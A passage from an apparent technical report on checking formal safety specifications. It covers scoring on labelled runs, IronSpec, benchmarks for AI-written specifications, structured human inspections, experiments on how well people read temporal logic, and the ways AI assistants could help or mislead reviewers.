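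The team found the most serious problem when they compared the trains' physical positions with the system's list. They constructed a run in which a train lost radio contact and then moved into a subsection that the system still listed as free. The system could then have sent another train in behind it.

The project found several dozen important problems, which led to changes in two revisions of the standard. The model itself then ran in real time in field tests with real trains. The problems found are good evidence that animation catches errors experts have missed, though nobody knows how many it missed. One problem appeared only later, in runs with Thales's train simulator, because the animated runs had never varied the length that trains report.

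### Scoring a specification on labelled runs

People can also label the examples first and then have a program check the specification against the labels. Suppose the shuttle's operators collect 20 recorded or simulated runs and label ten good and ten bad. The program computes the share of good runs that the specification accepts and the share of bad runs that it rejects. Both are necessary, because a specification that allows everything accepts every good run, and one that forbids everything rejects every bad run.

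The four formulas accept all ten good runs. They reject seven of the ten bad ones:

| Bad runs | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The shuttle hits the obstacle | Rejected by the first formula |
| 2 | The shuttle drives with its doors unlocked | Rejected by the second |
| 1 | The brake lights stay dark | Rejected by the fourth |
| 3 | The shuttle stops 5 m from a pedestrian, rolls 3 m forward and stops again | Accepted |

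The specification allows the shuttle to roll forward after stopping. The first formula requires only that the shuttle eventually stop, and in the last three runs it stops twice. The other formulas also hold, because the doors lock while the shuttle rolls and unlock when it stops, and the brake lights stay on throughout.

The engineers can add a fifth formula. Write X p for "p holds at the next step" and ∧ for "and":

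G((stopped ∧ detected) → X(detected → stopped)).

If the shuttle has stopped and the obstacle signal is on, the shuttle must still be stopped at the next step unless the signal has turned off. This rule rejects the three remaining runs, and both scores are now 100 per cent.

But if the obstacle is a broken-down van, the shuttle should steer around it slowly, and the signal stays on while the shuttle does so. The fifth formula forbids this, so the shuttle has to wait for a tow truck. None of the ten good runs included a van, so the scores could not reveal the mistake. Even if the operators had drawn the ten good runs at random from ordinary service, ten acceptances would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the specification rejects no more than about 26 per cent of good runs.

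### Making bad examples from good ones

Good examples are often easy to record, but bad ones may be rare or dangerous to produce. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a way to generate bad examples for computer programs. The title refers to automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check. Lahiri thinks validating these specifications is the main bottleneck, because only the user can finally judge whether one is right.

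His method starts from tests, which pair an input with its correct output. The specification should accept each pair. A program then alters the outputs, and the second score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. This can be done before anyone has written the program being specified.

In one example, expert reviewers gave a "strong" rating to GPT-4's specification for a program that lists the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result [2, 3], but it also accepts an empty list, which contains nothing that breaks either rule. It should have required an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. Across the evaluation, the automatic scores exposed three specifications that people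 had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

The second score depends on how the program alters the outputs. Lahiri says that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make, which is hard to arrange. A specification for the shuttle might reject a thousand randomly altered runs, most of them physically absurd, and still accept one in which the shuttle rolls towards a pedestrian.

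### Testing the specifications of verified systems

In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied ideas from software testing to specifications of systems that already had proofs. They describe their work as the first systematic effort of this kind, although Kemmerer proposed testing specifications in 1985. IronSpec works with the Dafny language and combines three methods.

The first is an automatic check of what the specification mentions. For example, a rule for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order, without relating it to the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that rule. The check flags such rules without running a verifier.

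In the second method, a tester picks an input and an output and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the pair as intended. For example, the tester might try to prove that the sorting rule rejects 42, 500 as the result of sorting 42, 1, 500. If that proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the rule accepts this result. Here the second proof succeeds, which confirms that the specification allows a program to lose a number.

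The third method changes the specification slightly and checks whether the system's existing proof still succeeds. Suppose the shuttle's specification requires it to stop within 20 m, a program changes this limit to 15 m, and the proof still succeeds. The original specification allows stops between 15 and 20 m that the modelled shuttle never makes, and a person has to decide whether the specification should allow them. IronSpec discards changes that make the specification weaker or vacuous, because the proof would still succeed after those.

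Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications. Six belonged to real verified systems, and in these they found ten errors, which the systems' developers confirmed:

- The automatic check led to five. Two were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, whose specification would have accepted an encryption program that returned a single zero byte whatever the message.
- Proofs about chosen examples led to three, all in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record even if attackers control some of them.
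- Changes to the specification led to the other two. One was in a file server, whose specification allowed two of its operations to return an error every time. Its developers already knew about that one.

The QBFT errors were in the description of what attackers can do, which is part of the world model. One assumption was too strict and stopped attackers from copying certain signatures from some messages and sending them on. Two others were too loose and let messages appear to carry signatures that their senders had never received. The errors roughly cancelled out, so the proof passed. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the strict assumption, the proof failed, and they found a run that broke the safety property.

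Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of the 61 changes that survived all the filters to be false alarms. Finding the file server's error took one or two hours, mostly spent understanding the system, which is little time compared with writing the proof. But changing the specification can miss a mistake in it that is also in the system, and they could not measure how many errors all three methods missed.

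### How benchmarks judge specifications written by AI

Language models can now write both programs and specifications, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well they do it. Scoring a specification requires a way to decide whether it is right, a problem many benchmarks avoid. The 2025 vericoding benchmark, for instance, supplies the specification and tests only whether an AI can write a program and prove that it meets the specification.

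Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, compare an AI's specification with one that people have checked. Their benchmark has 189 tasks in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. An automatic prover first tries to show that the AI's specification allows only what the reference allows, and also everything the reference allows. If the prover can't settle this, a program tests the specification on correct and incorrect examples. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, got 52.3 per cent of specifications right at the first attempt, compared with 72.6 per cent of programs and 4.9 per cent of proofs. (Ye and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it rejects everything wrong and "complete" if it accepts everything right. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.)

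*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems. The AI reads an English description, writes a specification, and must prove it equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. People spent about 25 minutes writing each hidden specification and another 15 reviewing it. The best systems completed the whole task for only one problem.

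A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the same problems (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026). The best agent completed 59 of them. Much of the remaining difficulty came from the references, 80 of which were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

In 48 of the 80, the author had made a mistake in translating the requirement into Lean. The most frequent mistake of this kind was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q", which affected 15 problems. For the shuttle, this mistake would turn "if an obstacle is detected, the shuttle stops" into a requirement that there always be an obstacle. Misinterpreting the English description was more common, affecting 21 problems. Another 13 references were sound, but the English description also allowed a different reading. For example, a description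 may leave open what a program should do with an empty list. An AI that chose the other reading failed the test.

The agents judged that up to 98.8 per cent of problems had received a valid specification, and Sosso and colleagues checked some of these judgements by hand. No agent could prove its specification equivalent to the reference for more than 67 of the 161 problems. The first figure may overstate the agents' success, since language models were judging language models, while the second clearly understates it. Together they suggest that current AI systems write good specifications for short, self-contained programs. Neither benchmark includes a setting like a street, where the specification has to cover people and machines that nobody programmed.

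Sosso and colleagues also report that proofs did not always expose bad specifications. For 34 of the flawed references, the Claude agent wrote a program and proved that it met the reference. Testing on examples did not reliably expose the flaws either. A separate project that tested the same references on automatically generated examples flagged only 18 problems as defective.

### Finding a case on which two specifications differ

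If an AI writes several specifications for the same request, a person could read them all, but there is often a quicker way. Call two of them φ₁ and φ₂. A program searches for a run that satisfies

φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂,

where ¬ means "not". Any such run is one that exactly one of the specifications allows. A person who says whether it should be allowed has rejected one of them without reading either. If a complete search finds no such run, the two specifications agree on everything in the model, and it doesn't matter which one the engineers use.

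Suppose φ₁ requires the shuttle to stay where it is while the obstacle signal is on, and φ₂ allows it to move as long as its path avoids the obstacle. Both forbid rolling towards a pedestrian, so asking the operators about that case would not help to choose between them. The search might instead find a case where the shuttle steers around a broken-down van, which φ₂ allows and φ₁ does not. The operators allow it, which rules out φ₁. The engineers did not have to think of the van, but their model had to include obstacles that a shuttle can steer around.

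If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to choose among 1,024.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, applies the idea to candidate programs. It looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs, turns these into tests, and asks the user to answer "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each. For example, some programs return [2] as the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], while others return [2, 2]. A user who rejects [2, 2] has specified that repeated elements should appear only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. That gain is large given how few answers users had to provide, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

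The method can only choose among the candidates it has. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 CLEVER problems and received 290 specifications, but only 15, covering 11 problems, matched the reference. Many of those references were flawed, so Claude was right not to match some of them. Still, if every candidate for the shuttle has the doors unlock in traffic, searching for differences between the candidates will not reveal that error.

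### The people who label the examples

All these methods add people's verdicts on examples to the trusted base. Judging one run is easier than judging a page of formulas, but the verdict can still be wrong, and experts may disagree. The Hybrid Level 3 standard left unclear whether a signal from a track detector should by itself change a train's recorded location. The Düsseldorf team decided it should not, partly because the standard's example scenarios then worked with fewer changes to the rules. The standard's writers later decided it should, and the team came to agree, so a test based on the team's first answer would have rejected the better rule.

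A label also depends on what the person can see. Suppose the shuttle brakes hard for a cyclist and stops with 5 m to spare, but a standing passenger falls and breaks a wrist. An operator who watches only the roadside recording will label the run good. The specification also accepts the run, which matches the label, so its score stays perfect.

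## Structured human review of specifications and what it catches

An operator who judges a run from the roadside recording misses the passenger's broken wrist because nobody is assigned to look inside the cabin. Since the 1970s, software engineers have developed review procedures that give each person something specific to look for. Researchers have measured how many errors some of these procedures catch.

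### Fagan's inspections

In 1976 IBM's Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described an inspection by a team of about four: the designer, the programmer who will write the code, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project. It has five steps:

1. The team gets an overview of the design.
2. Each member studies the documents alone, with a checklist of common errors.
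3. The team meets, and a reader (usually the programmer) paraphrases the design, covering every piece of logic at least once. The others look for errors but do not discuss how to fix them.
4. The designer or programmer corrects the errors.
5. The moderator checks the corrections. If they changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Paraphrasing makes it hard to skip a rule, since the reader has to say what it means. Fagan limits each session to two hours because most teams find fewer errors after that.

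At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers used inspections on a program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later tests found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so the inspections had caught 82 per cent of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer days instead of the estimated 62. These figures are impressive, but they cover one small program and were reported by the man who invented the method.

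Fagan defines an error as anything that causes a malfunction or a departure from the expected or specified result, so his teams could usually check a design against an earlier document. Reviewers of a safety specification have no earlier document, only what people meant. They can still paraphrase the shuttle's door rule as "whenever the shuttle has stopped, wherever that is, the doors unlock", and somebody may object, but the procedure includes no step for considering traffic.

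### Questions that a reviewer cannot answer with "yes"

*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how ordinary reviews go wrong. Reviewers receive a mass of documents three or four weeks before a large meeting and read as much as they can, which is often very little. Each reviewer is responsible for all the material, so no part gets close attention. A reviewer who is unsure can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

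The two were redeveloping flight software for the US Navy's A-7E aircraft, and they replaced the large meeting with questionnaires. Each questionnaire covers one property of the design and goes to people with the right background. For the software that handled the aircraft's devices, they divided the work as follows:

| Reviewer | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Expert on the device, not necessarily a programmer | Whether each assumption would hold for any device likely to replace the present one |
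| Programmer who has worked with such devices | Whether the assumptions and functions are enough for other programs to do their jobs |
| Avionics programmer | Whether the assumptions and the functions agree |

Parnas and Weiss thought that knowing little about the particular devices might help the avionics programmers, presumably because they could not fill gaps from memory.

The wording of the questions matters most. One of them is "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If the question were only whether such an assumption exists, a reviewer could answer "yes" without reading the document. Reviewers may also have to write a short program that uses the design. Afterwards they discuss their answers with the designers in groups of two to four.

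For the shuttle, it is better to ask reviewers to name three places where it might stop, and what a passenger would step into at each, than to ask "Is the door rule safe?", because anyone who has to name three places will probably think of the middle of a road.

Parnas and Weiss also had the designers list their assumptions separately, even when a function's description already implied them. For example, the designers of a module that reported the flight software's current mode assumed that mode changes take no time. A reader of the function's description could easily miss that assumption, but a reviewer who sees it on a list can ask what happens during a change. The same practice suits a world model, since many of the failures described earlier, including the moon over Thule and the wet runway at Warsaw, came from assumptions that nobody had questioned.

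They report that they found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts.

Scenario-based reading gives each reviewer a written procedure for finding a different class of fault. One reviewer might look for inconsistent data, such as a speed in kilometres per hour where another rule expects metres per second. A second might look for functions that do the wrong thing, and a third for functions that are missing or ambiguous.

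### Requirements as tables

The layout of a specification can also help its readers. Parnas and his colleagues wrote the A-7E's requirements partly as tables, and pilots who reviewed them found hundreds of errors of detail. Here is the shuttle's door rule in that style:

| | Moving | Stopped at a bus stop | Stopped elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency | Locked | Unlocked | Locked |
| Smoke in the cabin | Locked | Unlocked | ? |

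The one-line formula G(stopped → ¬locked) requires the doors to be unlocked whenever the vehicle is stopped, but it leaves out these distinctions. The table has a cell for each combination of conditions, and the author has to fill in every one. For smoke in the cabin with cars passing on both sides, the author must decide which danger is worse. A program can check that every situation falls under exactly one column and one row, but it can't detect that the author has left out a row, such as one for a passenger who has fallen against the door.

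The best-known use of such tables was at the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada. Two separate systems there can shut down a reactor, and both depend on software. When the regulator had to decide whether to license the station, engineers had already written the software and tested it extensively, but many design documents did not exist. The regulator asked Parnas for advice, and he proposed three steps:

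1. The station's designers and owner write a precise description of the required behaviour in tables, using the existing documents and what experts know about this type of reactor.
2. Analysts work backwards from the code and write tables of what each program actually does.
3. Reviewers prove that the two sets of tables agree.

The team then walked the regulators through the results. According to *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, the regulators concluded that the software was safe to use but that the owner should redesign it to make it easier to maintain. The paper calls the exercise, which ended in 1990, "successful but painful".

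The redesign also used tables, as described in *Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification* (Lawford, Froebel and Moum, 2001). This time the engineers wrote both the requirements and the design as tables. They then verified one against the other, as described in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012). That comparison could not reveal a wrong temperature limit in the requirements. Catching such an error required someone who knew reactors and could read the table.

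Leveson led a similar effort for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Her group wrote the system's requirements in a formal language meant for people who know aircraft rather than logic. Complicated conditions appear as tables. Each row is a simple statement, such as "the other aircraft is climbing", and each column marks a combination of those statements as true or false. The condition holds if at least one column matches the situation. A pilot can check one column at a time without having to work through nested brackets.

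The Darlington and TCAS II projects show that specialists can review a formal specification of a real safety system when it is written for them to read. Neither project was an experiment, so they can't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

### How many faults reviewers find

Experiments can measure what reviewers catch because the researchers know about many of the faults beforehand. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading. Some reviewers had only a general list of fault types, some had a detailed checklist like those used in industry, and the rest each followed one of the three scenarios. The 48 reviewers were graduate students working in teams of three. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies and reported the results in *Comparing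 Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

Each team inspected two requirements documents, written mostly in tables of the A-7E kind. One described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, with 24 pages and 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control, with 31 pages and 26 known faults. The researchers planted none of these faults. Reviewers had two hours to read alone and another two for a team meeting. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team reported:

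| Reading method | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water level | Students, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General list | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

Scenarios gave the best results on both documents and with both groups. Overall, they raised the professionals' rate from 21 to 38 per cent and the students' from 35 to 51 per cent. The checklist, which was the industry standard, did no better than the general list. Porter and Votta estimate that the three scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered, which makes the gain from scenarios more striking.

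The professionals' figures rest on only twelve inspections, four of them with scenarios, so the exact percentages carry little weight. The students may have done better because they were taking a course in formal methods. But even with the best method, the professionals missed more than 60 per cent of the known faults, in documents much shorter than most industrial ones. The true share was probably higher, since nobody knows how many faults the researchers themselves missed.

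These rates are far lower than Fagan's 82 per cent, but they measure something different. Fagan's teams inspected the design and code of a program, and he counted the remaining errors that turned up in later tests and use. Porter and his colleagues counted faults in requirements, where a reader often has to notice that something is missing.

On average, the team meetings did not increase the number of faults found. Professional teams found 5 per cent of the faults for the first time in meetings, but lost nearly 7 per cent that a reviewer had already found alone. Reviewers may have forgotten these faults, or colleagues may have convinced them that they were not faults. A team can avoid this loss with little effort by keeping every reviewer's written list and requiring a reason for each item it drops.

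*A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) found universal agreement that inspections are effective, but much less certainty about whether they are worth their cost. Inspections are easier to justify for safety-related software, and NASA still recommends peer reviews or inspections for all of it, including the requirements.

One could also send a specification to more teams. If each team independently catches 38 per cent of the faults, five teams together miss 0.62⁵, or about 9 per cent. But some faults are hard for every team to catch, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, so five real teams would miss more than 9 per cent.

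### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose that Ana finds 12 errors in the shuttle's specification and Ben finds 10, with 6 in common. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. If his 10 are half of them, there are 20 in total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, which leaves about 4 that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

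The result is rough because the numbers are so small. One fewer error in common would give a total of 24, and one more would give about 17.

The calculation also assumes that Ana and Ben are independent, meaning that Ben is no more likely to find an error Ana found than one she missed, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 30 errors, and each reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of the 15 easy ones but only a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 15 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 12 errors, including 7.5 that the other also finds. The formula gives 144/7.5, or about 19 errors in total, which would leave fewer than 3 to find, but between 13 and 14 actually remain, nearly all of them hard.

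If the reviewers share a blind spot, the errors in it don't affect the estimate. If neither Ana nor Ben thinks of wheelchairs, the specification could have 20 more errors about people in wheelchairs, and they would still calculate that 4 errors remain.

Dividing the work, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If Ana reads for missing functions and Ben for inconsistent data, they might find 12 and 10 errors with only 1 in common. The formula then gives a total of 120 errors, mostly because their instructions differed. Engineers who use scenarios therefore need two people on each scenario to estimate how many errors remain.

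A high estimate of undetected flaws from reviewers with the same instructions is a good reason to keep looking, though a low estimate is poor evidence that a specification is good.

### How well people read temporal logic

The reviewers in these experiments looked for faults in a document, but someone who approves a formal safety specification has to judge everything it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical measurements to the G and F operators introduced earlier.

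They gave 62 people a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by red robots, which never moved. Participants saw the grid and a specification of the blue robot's movements, and had to choose one of three answers:

- every plan that meets the specification wins;
- no plan can meet the specification;
- some plan meets the specification and loses.

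On average, participants got 45 per cent of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would get 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Many participants did lean towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This is the worst kind of error for a safety review, because the reviewer approves specifications that should have been rejected.

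Each participant saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. The format made no measurable difference to how well they did, though they tended to prefer the English. So the symbols can't be the whole problem. The hard part is apparently working out what a combination of rules permits.

People who knew formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would be perfect). The 13 most experienced participants were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues summarise earlier research by Vinter on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Short courses taught people to read the notation but not to draw the right conclusions from it. When formulas referred to familiar things, Vinter's participants tended to reason from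 what they knew about those things. The word *stopped* in the shuttle's formula may have this effect, since most people would assume that a vehicle that has stopped for a pedestrian stays where it is.

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". A control group answered without drawing any paths. The others had to draw three robot paths that met the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that met it and lost before they could answer "invalid". A program told some of the people drawing paths whether each path met the specification.

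| Group | Average accuracy | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy averaged 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. These averages exclude eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approval did not appear again. That bias may depend on how researchers set the task.

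The paths help explain why drawing them did so little good. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. And when a specification was invalid, people who drew correct paths were more likely to give the wrong answer. A single losing path refutes a specification, even if three winning paths seem like good evidence for it. One participant instead imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. A reachability calculation treats disturbances the same way, and reviewers could learn to do this too.

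Suppose that 200 of 1,000 specifications are bad and a reviewer judges both good and bad ones with 65 per cent accuracy. The reviewer approves 520 of the 800 good ones and 70 of the 200 bad ones. Bad specifications then make up 12 per cent of those approved, compared with 20 per cent before the review.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) found that researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to students' when working with linear temporal logic, which has the G and F operators but no numerical measurements. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Both groups made most of their errors when translating English into logic, which is what people do when they write specifications. Some left out a G or an F, or added one without noticing.

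Leaving out a G is an easy mistake with serious consequences. The formula "detected → F stopped" looks like the shuttle's stopping rule, but without a G in front it applies only to the first moment of the journey. If the obstacle signal is off at that moment, the formula holds even if the shuttle never stops for a later obstacle.

### From a game to a professional review

These reading tests were very different from a reactor review. Most participants were new to formal logic, and all were new to the game. The control group in the path-drawing study spent about two minutes on each specification. They worked alone and risked only a few dollars for a wrong answer. Professional reviewers know their field, can spend weeks on a document, and can ask the people who wrote it what they meant. They would surely do better on specifications as short as these.

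Professional specifications are longer than those in the capture-the-flag study, which had between 17 and 49 symbols. In the study, only the blue robot moved, and everybody knew exactly what counted as winning. On a real street, cyclists move too, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Siu and colleagues sensibly decline to use their percentages to predict how real reviews would go. But their results do refute the common assumption that a specification is easy to check because it is formal. They found 25 papers that made such a claim, and none had tested it on anyone except the paper's own authors.

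The inspection experiments are closer to practice because professionals spent hours reading realistic documents. These reviewers missed most of the faults. Both kinds of experiment suggest that reviewers need a specific question to answer, so "find a run in which somebody gets hurt" is probably a better instruction than "check that this is correct".

### What an AI assistant can add

None of these experiments gave participants an AI assistant, so they offer only indirect evidence about how much one would help. Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could show reviewers edge cases, meaning runs that meet the specification but may violate what its writers intended. Signal temporal logic makes some of these easy to find because it measures the margin by which a run meets a formula. If the shuttle must stop within 20 m, a run in which it stops after 19.97 m passes by 3 cm. A program can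 search for different runs with small margins and show reviewers, for example, the shuttle stopping 3 cm from a pedestrian.

Such a search would not find the fault in the door rule, because a run in which the door unlocks in traffic isn't a narrow pass. A language model might suggest that case based on accounts of road accidents in its training data. An ordinary program can then check whether the suggested run meets the specification, a judgment that many of the people who drew paths by hand got wrong. The reviewer only has to judge whether the run is acceptable. Suggesting edge cases is therefore the safest kind of AI help, because a mistaken suggestion wastes a little time but doesn't approve anything. The developers who used TiCoder were much better at judging programs with this kind of help.

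Paraphrases are riskier because a reviewer who reads only the English can approve a rule that isn't in the specification. Suppose an assistant renders G(stopped → ¬locked) as "the doors unlock only when the shuttle has stopped". That rule is sensible, but the formula means that the doors are unlocked *whenever* the shuttle has stopped, and it permits unlocked doors at full speed. Engineers can ask another language model to translate the English back into logic and have a program compare the two formulas. This catches many mistakes, but not a misreading that both models share. Even an accurate paraphrase may not help much, because participants did no better with English than with formulas.

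An assistant can also raise objections or write questions in the style of Parnas and Weiss for every rule, which would take a person days. There is some reason to expect useful objections, because when Sosso and colleagues tested AI agents on specifications that people had written and reviewed, half of those specifications turned out to be arguably wrong. But if an assistant raises 200 objections and each takes three minutes to consider, the reviewer needs ten hours, or five of Fagan's two-hour sessions. If only four are serious, the reviewer may stop reading carefully before reaching them.

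A greater danger is that reviewers rely on the assistant. Those who already lean towards approval will easily accept a message that no problems remain. Hurley and colleagues cite research in which people relied on an AI's advice more appropriately when they had to think for themselves before accepting it, although they disliked having to do so. A review could likewise require each person to submit a list of errors before seeing the assistant's.

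That order also protects the estimate of missed errors. If Ana and Ben both start from the assistant's list, Ana might report 12 errors and Ben 10, with all 10 of Ben's among Ana's 12. The formula then gives a total of 12 × 10 / 10 = 12 errors, which leaves none to find, but only because they copied from the same source.

AI also adds to the amount that people have to read. ARIA expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their assumptions, and a language model can write 10,000 lines of specifications in an afternoon. At Fagan's rate for inspecting the design of systems software, 130 lines an hour, a team would need 77 hours of meetings to inspect them, or about four weeks at two sessions a day. Each member would need another 100 hours to prepare. Fagan's rates for simpler software are four to six times as fast, but the team would still need several days.

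An AI that writes specifications should therefore have to keep them short. Engineers can help by deleting every assumption the proof doesn't use, and by giving reviewers only the rules that changed since the last inspection, plus any others those changes affect. Finding the affected rules requires care, because a one-line change to the definition of *stopped* alters what the door rule means without changing its text.
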